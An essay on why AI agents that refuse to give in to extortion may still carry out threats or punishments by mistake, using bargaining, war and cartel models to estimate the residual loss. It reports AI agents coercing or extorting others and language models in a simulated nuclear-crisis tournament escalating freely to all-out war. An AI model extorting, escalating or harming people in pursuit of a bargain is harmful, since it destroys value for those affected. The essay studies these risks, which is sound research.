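# Threats carried out by mistake among AI agents that refuse extortion

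## Why threats could be carried out even if every agent refuses to give in

Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain a concession that the target would not otherwise make. People extort one another with hostages, stolen files and compromising photographs, and AI agents (software systems that pursue goals on someone's behalf with little supervision) may come to do so too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the conflicts that such agents could cause, with people or other AI systems as the targets. Some writers on decision theory expect sufficiently advanced agents to refuse to give in, and expect extortion to die out because it would no longer gain anything. An agent might still carry out a threat by mistake, and between powerful agents one mistake could destroy a great deal. How much value would be lost, and whether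 agents able to inspect one another would lose less, depends on how the mistakes arise.

### Threats and refusal

A threat is a declared policy of harming another party unless it complies, where carrying out the harm leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. A bank's warning that it will repossess a house after missed payments is not a threat in this sense, because repossession recovers some of the bank's money and the bank would do it even if warnings never influenced borrowers. The prompts in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) include a rude diner who does make a threat, telling a restaurant owner to hand over $10,000 at once or the diner will destroy the meal. Destroying the meal gains the diner nothing, so it is worth doing, if at all, only because the owner might pay to prevent it.

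Similarly, a retailer's AI purchasing agent might threaten to flood a supplier's ordering system with junk requests unless the supplier's AI sales agent cuts its price by 15 per cent. Carrying out the threat would use up some of the retailer's computing time and probably lose it a supplier.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her and considers only this one exchange, he pays, since $9,000 is better than nothing. But paying also shows Alice and everyone else that Bob pays, so the true price is higher than $1,000, perhaps much higher. The US government's public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands follows this logic.

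A refusal policy is a rule for answering threats and unfair demands so that the other side gains nothing by making them. The simplest policy is never to give in. A subtler one is to give in with a calculated probability, low enough that the threatener still doesn't gain on average. A rule can look sensible and still fail to meet this definition. For example, the prompts with the rude diner instruct a language model never to give in to silly or underwhelming threats and always to give in to highly effective ones, which rewards a threatener for threatening greater harm.

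The case for refusal rests on choosing a policy before any threat arrives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) compares "always pay" with "never pay" as whole policies, ignoring what the agent has already observed. A blackmailer who can predict the agent's behavior will blackmail it only if its policy is to pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an extreme version called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

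An agent that reasons only from the moment the blackmail letter arrives will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this and sends the letter. Functional decision theory, which the paper defends, has an agent choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in the mind of anyone predicting it. Such an agent refuses to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts the refusal doesn't send the letter.

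It is an open question whether all advanced agents would end up refusing to give in to threats. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, a threatener with visible source code could verifiably commit to following through, and a target that predicts this might decide to give in. Perfect mutual prediction doesn't obviously favour the target. But suppose that every agent does refuse.

### Why anything is left to carry out

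If every agent refuses to give in, a threat gains nothing and carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off, so no agent should make one. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton discusses a broader form of this puzzle from the study of war, which is why intelligent, rational actors would arrive at an outcome when they all prefer a different one. Clifton's main answers are that they have private information they cannot or will not disclose, that they cannot credibly commit to a peaceful settlement, or that they fail to coordinate. Malfunction is another possible cause, so there are at least four ways harm can occur among agents that never give in.

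Refusing to give in protects an agent only if the threatener knows it will refuse, and the threatener can be wrong about that. Suppose that Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses. Her threat gains her $1,000 if he pays and loses her $500 if he does not, so it is worth making whenever she puts the chance of payment above one third. Bob never pays, but Alice has met many people who do, so she puts the chance at 40 per cent. She makes the threat, Bob refuses, and she presses the button. Bob loses all of his $10,000, and Alice loses $500.

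Mechanical Blackmail has the same problem. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009, the refuser loses $900 on average, which is still better than always paying $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than paying, so an agent that follows functional decision theory pays. (*Functional Decision Theory* gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the agent pays, but that would mean an average loss of only $110; the argument works with 0.11 per cent.) Even when refusing is the better policy for the agent, it can destroy more value in total, because paying only transfers $1,000 to the blackmailer, whereas the $900 is an average over rare disasters in which value is lost.

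Two agents can also each mistake the other for an extortionist. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without agreeing on what counts as fair. In one of their games, two players each choose option A or option B. If both choose A, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If the first player's agent aims for the largest total and the second player's agent aims to protect whoever does worse, the first holds out for A and the second for B, and each sees the other as demanding more than a fair share. If both refuse to give in, they get nothing, although neither tried to extort anything.

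Clifton describes a related problem, in which two agents must each commit to a range of acceptable settlements before knowing the other's range. Depending on what each expects, a narrow range can be the best choice for both, and the two ranges may not overlap.

Agents that refuse extortion may still punish others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* separates extortion from retaliation, which also hurts both sides but follows only an uncooperative or harmful act. A potential victim may hold counterthreats in reserve, or adopt a policy of punishing anyone who makes a threat. A world of refusers might therefore contain many standing policies of punishment, since these help keep violations unprofitable. Each policy depends on detecting violations, and detectors make errors. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down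 a British plane whose crew had done nothing hostile, killing both people aboard. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. A milder case among AI agents would be a routine security scan that resembles a break-in and triggers an automatic loss of access.

An agent may also fail to do what it decided to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one, and 86 per cent of the crises had at least one such accident. One of the models, GPT-5.2, reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, once from a final nuclear warning and once from an expanded but still limited nuclear campaign.

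No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that conceded something, so the games roughly represent agents that do not give in. But the models also escalated freely, which no refusal policy calls for, and GPT-5.2's choices were extreme even before accidents changed them. Payne built the accidents into the simulation, so their frequency does not indicate how often real systems make such mistakes.

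In this design, only the side that had the accident knew it was one. The opponent saw a harsher act and had to guess at the intention. This detail carries over well to AI agents. A lost message can cause the same problem. If an agent accepts a fair offer but its acceptance never arrives, it looks to the other side exactly like an agent that rejected the offer.

These cases involve three kinds of error. Incomplete information means not knowing another agent's payoffs or program, and it explains Alice's mistake about Bob. Misperception means misreading what another agent did, wants or demanded, as with the friendly plane taken for an attacker and the sincere demand taken for extortion. Execution error means that an agent does something other than what its policy or intention prescribed, as in Payne's accidents. Some cases involve more than one kind. Payne's opponents misperceived because of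 someone else's execution error, and the quarrel over fairness also involves incomplete information, since neither negotiator knows what standard the other was built to follow. Learning this would remove the suspicion of extortion, but the two would still have to agree on a standard.

In each of these cases, an agent carries out a threat or punishment by mistake. It would not have done so if its information had been correct and it had acted without error.

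### Agents that can read one another

Some of these errors might be smaller between programs than between people, because one program can, in principle, read another. Game theorists study this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. But CliqueBot defects even when the difference in code is trivial, so a later program, DupocBot, instead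 searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one.

In extortion, the hope is that a threatener could read a refuser's program, see that it will never pay, and leave it alone. This would have stopped Alice, but it would not have saved the British plane, because that error was about an event in the world rather than anyone's program. It also does nothing to prevent an accident that happens between deciding and acting.

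Complete access is a strong assumption. Transparency, meaning how much one agent can learn about another's program, comes in degrees. Duclaux and colleagues model the intermediate cases by giving each program beliefs about how likely its opponent is to be running each possible program. An agent might be able to question another model without seeing its weights, or might know only that the same company made them both. Agents also need to verify that what another agent discloses about itself is true and describes the program it actually runs. Otherwise, a bluffer can publish a refuser's code and run something else.

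Clifton suggests that advanced agents could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, but gives reasons why this might not be enough. Early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can disclose anything reliably. If an agent is very complex, others may be able to learn whether it is willing to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Small improvements in credibility could also make matters worse by encouraging agents to commit to more threats. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that mutual transparency through readable code had yet to find practical applications.

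### The three factors of the loss

The residual loss is the value still destroyed by threats or punishments carried out by mistake when every agent follows a refusal policy. The average loss per dealing is the product of three factors: how often a threat or punishment is in place, how often it is then set off by mistake, and how much it destroys when that happens.

In Mechanical Blackmail, a refuser faces a threat in 0.09 per cent of cases. The threat is then certain to be carried out, because the refuser will not pay, and the refuser loses $1,000,000, which makes the average loss $900. A standing punishment used as a deterrent, by contrast, may be in place in every dealing and almost never misfire. If one innocent act in 100,000 set off a penalty of the same size (an invented rate), the average loss would be $10 per dealing. Universal refusal, if everyone knew of it, could bring the frequency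 of extortionate threats close to zero, but the deterrents would remain. The amount destroyed varies more than the frequency of threats or the chance that they are carried out, ranging from a restaurant meal to, on some accounts, a large part of the long-run future's potential value.

The factors also work against one another. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She must then believe the chance of payment is above 71 per cent, instead of one third, for a threat to be worthwhile, so she will threaten less often. But each threat she carries out now destroys $13,500 instead of $10,500, assuming Bob can go $1,000 into debt. Bob's button reduces the expected loss only if it prevents more than about 22 per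 cent of Alice's mistaken threats.

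## Models of a single bargain: disagreement about fairness and ignorance of the other side

An agent that refuses every unfair demand loses everything at stake whenever it meets one. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder thinks an equal split is fair and turns down any offer below $5. A proposer who knows this does best by offering $5. But a proposer who believes it has earned $6 will offer $4, and both get nothing.

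### Refusing by lottery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the dangers of AI, proposed a rule that wastes less. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better to make a fair one. He set out the rule in a work of fiction in which children divide 12 sweets. A child offered 5 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the child who tried to keep 7 expects slightly less than the fair share of 6.

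In general, let F be what the responder considers a fair share for the proposer, and let x be the larger share that the proposer demands. If the responder accepts with probability q, the proposer expects qx. The demand doesn't pay as long as qx is below F, so the responder sets q just below F/x. A higher probability would reward unfair demands, and a lower one would destroy more than deterrence requires. The average loss is therefore about 1 − F/x of the pie. This equals (x − F)/x, the excess as a fraction of the demand. With $10 to divide and F = $5, the results are:

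| Proposer demands | Responder accepts (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects (about) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 98% | $5 | $4.80 | 2% |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

Little money is lost when the two sides disagree only slightly about what is fair. The responder bears almost the whole loss, since the proposer still expects nearly $5, but it does better than a responder that always refuses, which gets nothing in any of these cases. Cruder lotteries also deter low offers. If the responder accepted with a probability equal to the fraction it was offered, the proposer would again do best by offering half, but the responder would turn down $4 six times in ten and $1 nine times in ten.

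The loss is the same whether the proposer is an extortionist or sincerely holds a different idea of fairness. An exception for sincere proposers would defeat the purpose of refusing, because proposers would gain by convincing themselves that they deserved more, and developers would gain by building agents that believed it. In the game from Stastny and colleagues, option A gives the two players 4 and 1, and option B gives each of them 2. An agent that considers B fair accepts a demand for A slightly less than half the time, so the players' combined payoff averages about 2.5, instead of 5 from A or 4 from B.

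The rule also works where refusal does active harm. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. Suppose both think it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. One driver instead commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability q, the committed driver expects 5q − 100(1 − q), which is less than 2 if q is below 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. So the other driver swerves about 97 per cent of the time and crashes about 3 per cent. That driver expects about −4, compared with −100 for one who never swerves.

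Even a 3 per cent chance of a crash leaves the pair expecting about −2 points between them, when the coin toss would have given them 4. That average loss of about 6 points is more than they stood to gain by cooperating.

The same formula gives the average total loss in both games. To make a demand unprofitable, the demander's average loss from the lottery must be at least g, the amount the demand would have gained it. If each unit of harm to the demander comes with r units of harm to the target, the total loss is about g(1 + r). In Chicken, g is 3 and r is 99/105, which gives 5.8. The size of the disaster has almost no effect on this total, because if a crash were ten times worse for both drivers, the rule would make it about ten times rarer.

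The ratio r has a large effect, and it is high when a weapon hurts its target much more than its user. In the example where Alice demands $1,000, pressing the button costs her $500 and costs Bob his $10,000. Her threat is unprofitable only if Bob pays less than a third of the time. If she threatens him anyway, she presses the button about two thirds of the time, and they lose an average of about $7,000 between them, seven times what she demanded.

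These losses arise only if someone makes the demand. A demander who knows the rule and shares the target's idea of what is fair has no reason to make it.

### When the lottery costs more

A responder that uses the lottery has to stick to its refusals. Suppose that whenever the lottery rejects a $9–$1 split, the responder then accepts an equal one. The proposer gets $9 five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, about $7.20 on average, so it gains by opening with an unfair demand. The responder could instead reject every opening offer, haggle until the other side will concede no more, and apply the lottery only to the final offer. But sometimes a proposer has an honest reason to come back with a better offer, perhaps because it tried its alternative and found it worse than expected. A responder that can't reconsider loses that trade too.

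Another objection is that the losses could be far larger outside such simple games. When two interchangeable players divide ten identical dollars, almost anyone would consider an equal split fair. A real negotiation may cover dozens of issues, with unequal contributions and no agreed way of measuring them. If one side demands twice what the other considers fair, the rule destroys half the value, and at ten times it destroys 90 per cent, which is nearly as bad as never giving in. In Yudkowsky's story the children refuse less and less often because they learn to agree on what is fair. Agents with little in common may not be able to learn this safely, since an agent that revised its standard after every failed bargain would encourage others to hold out until it did.

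To calculate the probability, the responder also has to know what the demander stands to gain and lose. The usual advice for a responder that knows nothing about this is to refuse outright. One that knows a little can give in occasionally, as long as it is sure it does so too rarely to reward the demand.

A disagreement about fairness that would cause only small losses if the agents knew each other's payoffs can be disastrous if they don't. Suppose the driver in Chicken can't rule out that the opponent would lose only 10 points in a crash instead of 100. To be safe, the driver has to swerve slightly less than 80 per cent of the time. If the opponent would in fact lose 100, the average loss rises from about 6 points to about 41. If the driver refuses outright, the crash is certain and the pair loses 204 points.

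Sometimes no one is making a demand, as when a boulder rolls down a hill toward a driver. The driver should swerve, because swerving doesn't make future boulders more likely. If somebody pushed the boulder to make drivers swerve, the driver should treat it as that person's demand and apply the lottery. This rule gives extortionists a reason to disguise their threats as natural events, or to send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate. An agent on guard against disguised threats may also mistake an ordinary accident for one and refuse to swerve.

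### Demands made in ignorance

The side making a demand may be just as ignorant. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states would ever fight, given that fighting is costly. If two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum, fighting is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions c and d of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c and p + d.

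Even a prize that can't be divided needn't lead to war, because the parties can compensate each other or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

So something must stop the two sides from finding a settlement in that range. Overconfidence could, because if both states are certain of victory, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 satisfies both. But fully rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. If their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and both could avoid a war by sharing what they know. Fearon's explanation is that each also has a reason to lie, since a state that appears stronger or more willing to fight gets a better settlement.

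Slantchev's lecture notes *Causes of War* (2005) give a worked example. Countries A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65 per cent chance of winning a war and would spend $2 billion on it, so war is worth $4.5 billion to A. Only B knows how much B would spend on a war. A believes there is a 30 per cent chance that B is strong and would spend $1 billion, and a 70 per cent chance that B is weak and would spend $4 billion. War is worth $2.5 billion to a strong B and minus $0.5 billion to a weak B, so a weak B would rather give up the whole territory than fight.

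If A demands $7.5 billion worth of land, B accepts whether it is strong or weak. If A demands everything, a weak B gives in and a strong B fights, so A expects 0.7 × $10 billion plus 0.3 × $4.5 billion, or $8.35 billion. This is more than $7.5 billion, so A demands everything and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. A war with a strong B costs the two countries $3 billion between them, so the average loss is $0.9 billion, or 9 per cent of the territory's value. A would demand the smaller amount only if it thought the chance of facing a strong B was above about 45 per cent.

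Slantchev stresses that A has not miscalculated. It knew the odds and took a gamble worth taking. The war still counts as a mistaken execution, because A would have asked for less if it had known that B was strong. Only better information could have prevented the war, not better reasoning, and A cannot get that information by asking B.

The result also holds with more than two kinds of opponent. Fearon proves that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own cost of fighting is low enough. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum D, and there is plenty of territory left to demand. Fearon's condition for the best demand then implies a risk of war of (1 − c/D)/2, where c is A's cost. The risk is 25 per cent if A's cost is half of D, and it approaches 50 per cent as A's cost falls towards zero.

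Software agents can profit from the same gamble. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared how 216 people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents, which use probability theory to update their beliefs, played the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, using aggressive proposals that the other side frequently rejected. A rejected trade is a much smaller loss than a war, but the result shows that a profitable strategy can include frequent failures.

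A can't rely on B's word that it is strong. If A did, a weak B would also claim to be strong, because passing for strong is worth $2.5 billion to it. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargain, statements that carry no risk or expense for the speaker change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose its demand at random.

Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and such warnings did little to change German leaders' minds. A state's resolve is more believable when it does something a less determined state might not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, but mobilising can itself make war more likely. States also rarely reveal facts that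 lose their value once the opponent knows them, such as war plans.

A refusal policy could prevent war in Slantchev's example or make it more likely, depending on whether A knows about the policy. Suppose a weak B commits to fighting slightly more than 22 per cent of the time if A demands everything. Demanding everything is then worth less than $7.5 billion to A, so if A knows about the policy, it makes the safe demand and there is no war. If A doesn't know, it demands everything as before, and the risk of war rises from 30 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average loss doubles, from $0.9 billion to about $1.8 billion, because wars are more frequent and those with a weak B are more expensive.

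How much a war destroys also depends on whether the parties can stop partway. In an extension of the example, Slantchev supposes that each battle costs a weak B $500 million and a strong B only $100 million. A weak B that fought five battles would have spent $2.5 billion, which is all it could hope to gain by posing as strong. After five battles, A can believe that B is strong and offer a settlement. Most real wars end in a roughly similar way. Slantchev reports that only about 36 per cent of wars since 1815 ended in a clear-cut military victory. Alice's button, by contrast, does all its damage at once, so no one can learn anything from her pressing it in time to limit the damage.

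### Choosing not to look

AI agents might be able to skip the battles by working out each side's chance of winning and dividing the resource accordingly. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), an essay by Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, points out that each agent might suspect the other of bluffing about its chances and have no way to check. Agents that can read each other's programs and verify each other's strength might overcome that problem. DiGiovanni's more recent work argues that they could still fight, because each may have a reason not to read the other's program until it is too late.

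The argument uses a model from DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). Two AI agents, again called Alice and Bob, want to divide a resource, and each commits to a program to bargain for it. If the programs make compatible demands, the agents split the resource. If Alice's program insists on 50 per cent and Bob's on 70 per cent, each agent does what its program prescribes when bargaining fails, which may be to fight. The programs can be conditional. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually agree, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before committing, each agent can open or close channels through which it would learn what the other has committed to. The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither agent has private information of the kind Fearon describes.

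Without bluffing or secrecy, it seems that the two agents should always be able to make their demands compatible. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni considers three ways they might try to do this.

Bob could read Alice's program before committing to his own. If she has registered it on a server that both trust, he can find out what she will demand and choose a program that fits. But Alice can anticipate this and include a clause that demands more if Bob visited the server before locking in his program. If he looked, he probably did so to adapt to her, and an agent that adapts will probably accept less. Even if she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server, wait for Bob to look, and then lock in a high demand.

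Bob therefore has to choose between a safe but poor deal and a risky one that may be better. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a fight destroys all of it, and Alice takes 70 from anyone who looks. If Bob looks, he gets 30. If he commits to an equal split without looking, he gets 50 when Alice's demand is compatible and nothing when it isn't. He does better on average by not looking if he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 60 per cent, so he could sensibly accept a risk of almost 40 per cent that they destroy everything.

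Alice might well prefer Bob to look, since she would lose from a fight too. She could promise not to punish him for looking, but the promise helps only if Bob can verify it before he sees the rest of her program.

Bob could instead commit without looking, to a program that backs down when demands clash. It would make an opening demand, check whether that demand is compatible with Alice's, and lower it if not. This has the same weakness as looking first. Alice gains by adding a clause that demands more from any program that backs down, and Bob, expecting this, may prefer a program that doesn't. (Programs that renegotiate only with counterparts who haven't raised their demands in response avoid this trap.)

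The remaining possibility is that the two don't need to look, because they think alike. If both follow functional decision theory, or something similar, each could choose a fair demand and expect the same reasoning to lead the other to do likewise. DiGiovanni replies that sharing a decision theory isn't enough, because they may still model the situation differently, attend to different evidence, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. They may also have different evidence when they commit.

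Evolution or training would not necessarily make agents bargain alike. DiGiovanni argues in a 2023 essay that how well a bargaining method works depends on whom the agent bargains with. Two agents that learned among different counterparts could both be highly capable and still bargain differently.

The essay raises a similar problem for the policy of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness, which is roughly Yudkowsky's rule. The policy prevents conflict if almost every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side chooses its own policy as the best response to it. But an agent that follows the policy avoids adjusting to the other side, because adjusting would invite exploitation. The other side can reason the same way, and may commit to a high demand regardless of the target's policy, hoping that most targets will give in.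 Random rejection would make that commitment unprofitable on average, but it can't undo a commitment already made, and both sides then bear the losses calculated above.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences may want to commit as early as possible, and may do so too soon, with disastrous results. DiGiovanni's argument is related but doesn't require anyone to hurry. Bob might have plenty of time to read Alice's program and still expect to do better by not reading it.

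Many game theorists would expect rational agents to avoid such clashes by reaching a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's choice is the best response to what the others do. If Bob insists on 70 per cent, Alice would usually do better to accept 30 than to fight, so incompatible demands are not normally an equilibrium. But to respond this way, Alice has to know, or correctly guess, what Bob's program will do. DiGiovanni objects that the agents have a reason not to find out before they commit, which makes equilibrium a poor prediction of their behaviour.

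DiGiovanni considers several defences of the prediction. One is that rational agents will have accurate beliefs about each other because they can study each other's past behaviour, and formal results show that players who learn in this way can converge on equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in the case at hand. Bob's past decisions reflected his beliefs about other agents at the time, which have presumably changed since. The stakes may also have been much lower, or some authority may have kept order. Alice has to extrapolate to a situation that neither has faced, and there are several reasonable ways to do that from the evidence she has.

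DiGiovanni thinks it realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, each with its own style of reasoning. An agent that predicted others by asking what it would do in their place could then be accurate about agents in its own cluster, but not about those outside it. This suggests that two copies of the same model would be less likely to misjudge each other than two systems built by different companies. DiGiovanni also disputes the claim that equilibrium describes real behaviour well, because people often depart from it even in games with far fewer possible strategies than AI agents would have.

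The more refined Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows players to be uncertain about each other's private information, such as B's cost of war in Slantchev's example, but it still assumes that each player responds correctly to how the others act on that information. Each of DiGiovanni's agents is uncertain how the other acts on its private information, because it doesn't know which program the other has chosen.

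DiGiovanni doesn't claim that a clash is inevitable. The 2023 essay predicts that capable agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. Neither essay estimates how often demands would clash, so the argument shows how losses could persist between agents able to read each other, but not how large those losses would be.

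The argument also gives Bob no general reason to remain ignorant. DiGiovanni warns against explaining Bob's choice as a wish to "move first", because this would suggest that he should ignore all of Alice's commitments. He would then ignore even an offer to change their bargaining in a way that left both at least as well off. Looking hurts Bob only if Alice responds by demanding more. Whether she would may depend on what he looks at, so he could have good reason to read such an offer but not her demands.

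## Models of repeated dealings: punishment set off by noisy signals

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can enforce their own agreements, because each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent has promised not to flood a supplier's ordering system, and the supplier's sales agent will suspend the retailer's account if it does. If the supplier can see exactly who sent what, the retailer keeps its promise and the supplier never suspends the account, so the threat harms neither side, however long the suspension would last.

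But when the evidence is imperfect, a rush of genuine orders may look like a flood, and the supplier will then suspend a retailer that has done nothing wrong. The supplier can't promise to overlook genuine rushes, because it can't tell them from floods, and a retailer that expected a flood to go unpunished would send one.

### The price of an unreliable detector

Let g be what an agent gains by cheating once, and S what the penalty costs it. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a violation brings the penalty, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that a compliant act does. A cheat gains g and loses dS on average, while an honest agent loses fS. Cheating doesn't pay as long as (d − f)S is at least g, so the smallest sufficient penalty is g/(d − f). An honest agent suffers it with probability f, which makes its average loss per dealing

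fS = g/(d/f − 1).

The ratio d/f, called the likelihood ratio, is the number of times likelier the penalty is after a violation than after compliance. With g = 1 and d = 0.9, the results are:

| False-alarm rate (f) | Likelihood ratio (d/f) | Smallest sufficient penalty | Honest agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.5 |

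From the top row to the bottom row, the penalty grows by about half, but the loss grows more than fortyfold, mainly because honest agents suffer the penalty 30 times as often.

Missed violations also hurt honest agents, because the penalty must be larger to make up for the cheats who escape it. If the false-alarm rate f stays at 0.1 and the detection rate d falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the penalty has to rise from 1.25 to 10. An honest agent then loses 1 on average, as much as it would have gained by cheating. If d is no higher than f, no penalty deters cheating.

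Unlike the losses from Yudkowsky's lottery, this one recurs in every dealing, even among agents that refuse extortion and always keep their promises.

The formula gives the smallest loss for a given detector, and a harsher penalty than necessary raises the loss in proportion. If the supplier's only available penalty costs the retailer 10, and f is 0.1, an honest retailer loses 1 per dealing instead of 0.125. The supplier could fix this by imposing the penalty after one alarm in eight, if the retailer knows the odds. It is harder to fix the problem of not knowing g. If the supplier suspects that some retailers would gain 5 by cheating, it needs a penalty of 6.25 to deter them, and every honest retailer then loses 0.625 per dealing.

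Punishing usually hurts the punisher too. If the punisher loses c units for each unit the punished agent loses, the average total loss is g(1 + c)/(d/f − 1). Bob's button hurts him half as much as it hurts Alice, so c is 0.5 and the total loss would rise by half. If each agent polices the other, the total loss doubles.

A punisher can often improve the ratio by acting only on the most incriminating evidence. Suppose that one pattern in the supplier's logs follows 30 per cent of floods but only 0.1 per cent of honest dealings. If the supplier punishes only when it sees this pattern, it misses most violations and needs a penalty of about 3.3, but honest retailers lose only about 0.003 on average. That is less than a third of the loss in the table's top row, because false alarms are far rarer, though each one does more damage.

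### Price wars that nobody provoked

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes the same difficulty in cartels. In the model, firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price drops both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return for a fixed period to the output they would choose without an agreement, and then resume colluding. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

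No firm in this model ever cheats, and price wars start only because demand drops. The firms know this, since each can work out that its rivals would not have profited from cheating. They fight anyway, because if they ignored low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, cheating would become profitable and they could no longer rule it out. Once a price war has begun, no firm can gain by being the only one not to fight.

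An agent may therefore have to carry out a punishment that it is sure the other side doesn't deserve. If it is sure only because it infers that the deterrent must have worked, showing mercy would destroy the deterrent. It can safely show mercy if it has new evidence that would have looked different after a violation, because using that evidence raises d/f. An independent record of what the retailer sent would be evidence of this kind, and inspecting the retailer's code might be.

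Green and Porter give an example in which a trade association publishes prices every week. In a normal week the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms collude for 40 weeks on average before a war, so they spend about a fifth of their time in price wars although nobody cheats. Porter had estimated roughly these figures for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, and Green and Porter treat his estimates as presumptive evidence that the cartel worked this way. In the model, price wars keep the cartel going, although they were usually read as signs that a cartel was falling apart.

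The firms bear this loss, but their customers pay lower prices. A wrongly suspended account or a mistaken missile strike usually brings no similar benefit to others.

Porter also found that a cartel does best by producing somewhat more than a monopolist would. It gives up some profit in normal times, but its price wars can be shorter or rarer. Other kinds of agents could do something similar by settling for a less ambitious agreement that leaves each side with less to gain by breaking it.

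### Judging several dealings at once

The expression g/(d/f − 1) appears in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. Two partners repeatedly choose whether to work or shirk, then both see a good or bad result, which is more likely to be bad if someone shirked. In the best equilibrium that treats them alike, each partner's average payoff falls short of the full-cooperation payoff by exactly this amount. Partners must care enough about the future for the punishment to deter them, but caring more than that doesn't reduce the loss, because the expression contains no term for patience.

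Reviewing the evidence in batches of n dealings divides an honest retailer's average loss per dealing by n. Suppose the supplier reviews three dealings together and imposes the penalty only if all three look bad. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an honest retailer is penalized in 1 of every 1,000 reviews, and a retailer that cheats once per batch is penalized in 9 of every 1,000. To offset a gain of 1 from cheating, the penalty must therefore be 1/0.008, or 125. An honest retailer loses 0.125 per review, the same as when the supplier judged each dealing separately, but each review now covers three dealings, so the loss is about 0.04 per dealing. Cheating several times within a batch doesn't help the retailer, because each further violation makes the penalty nine times as likely.

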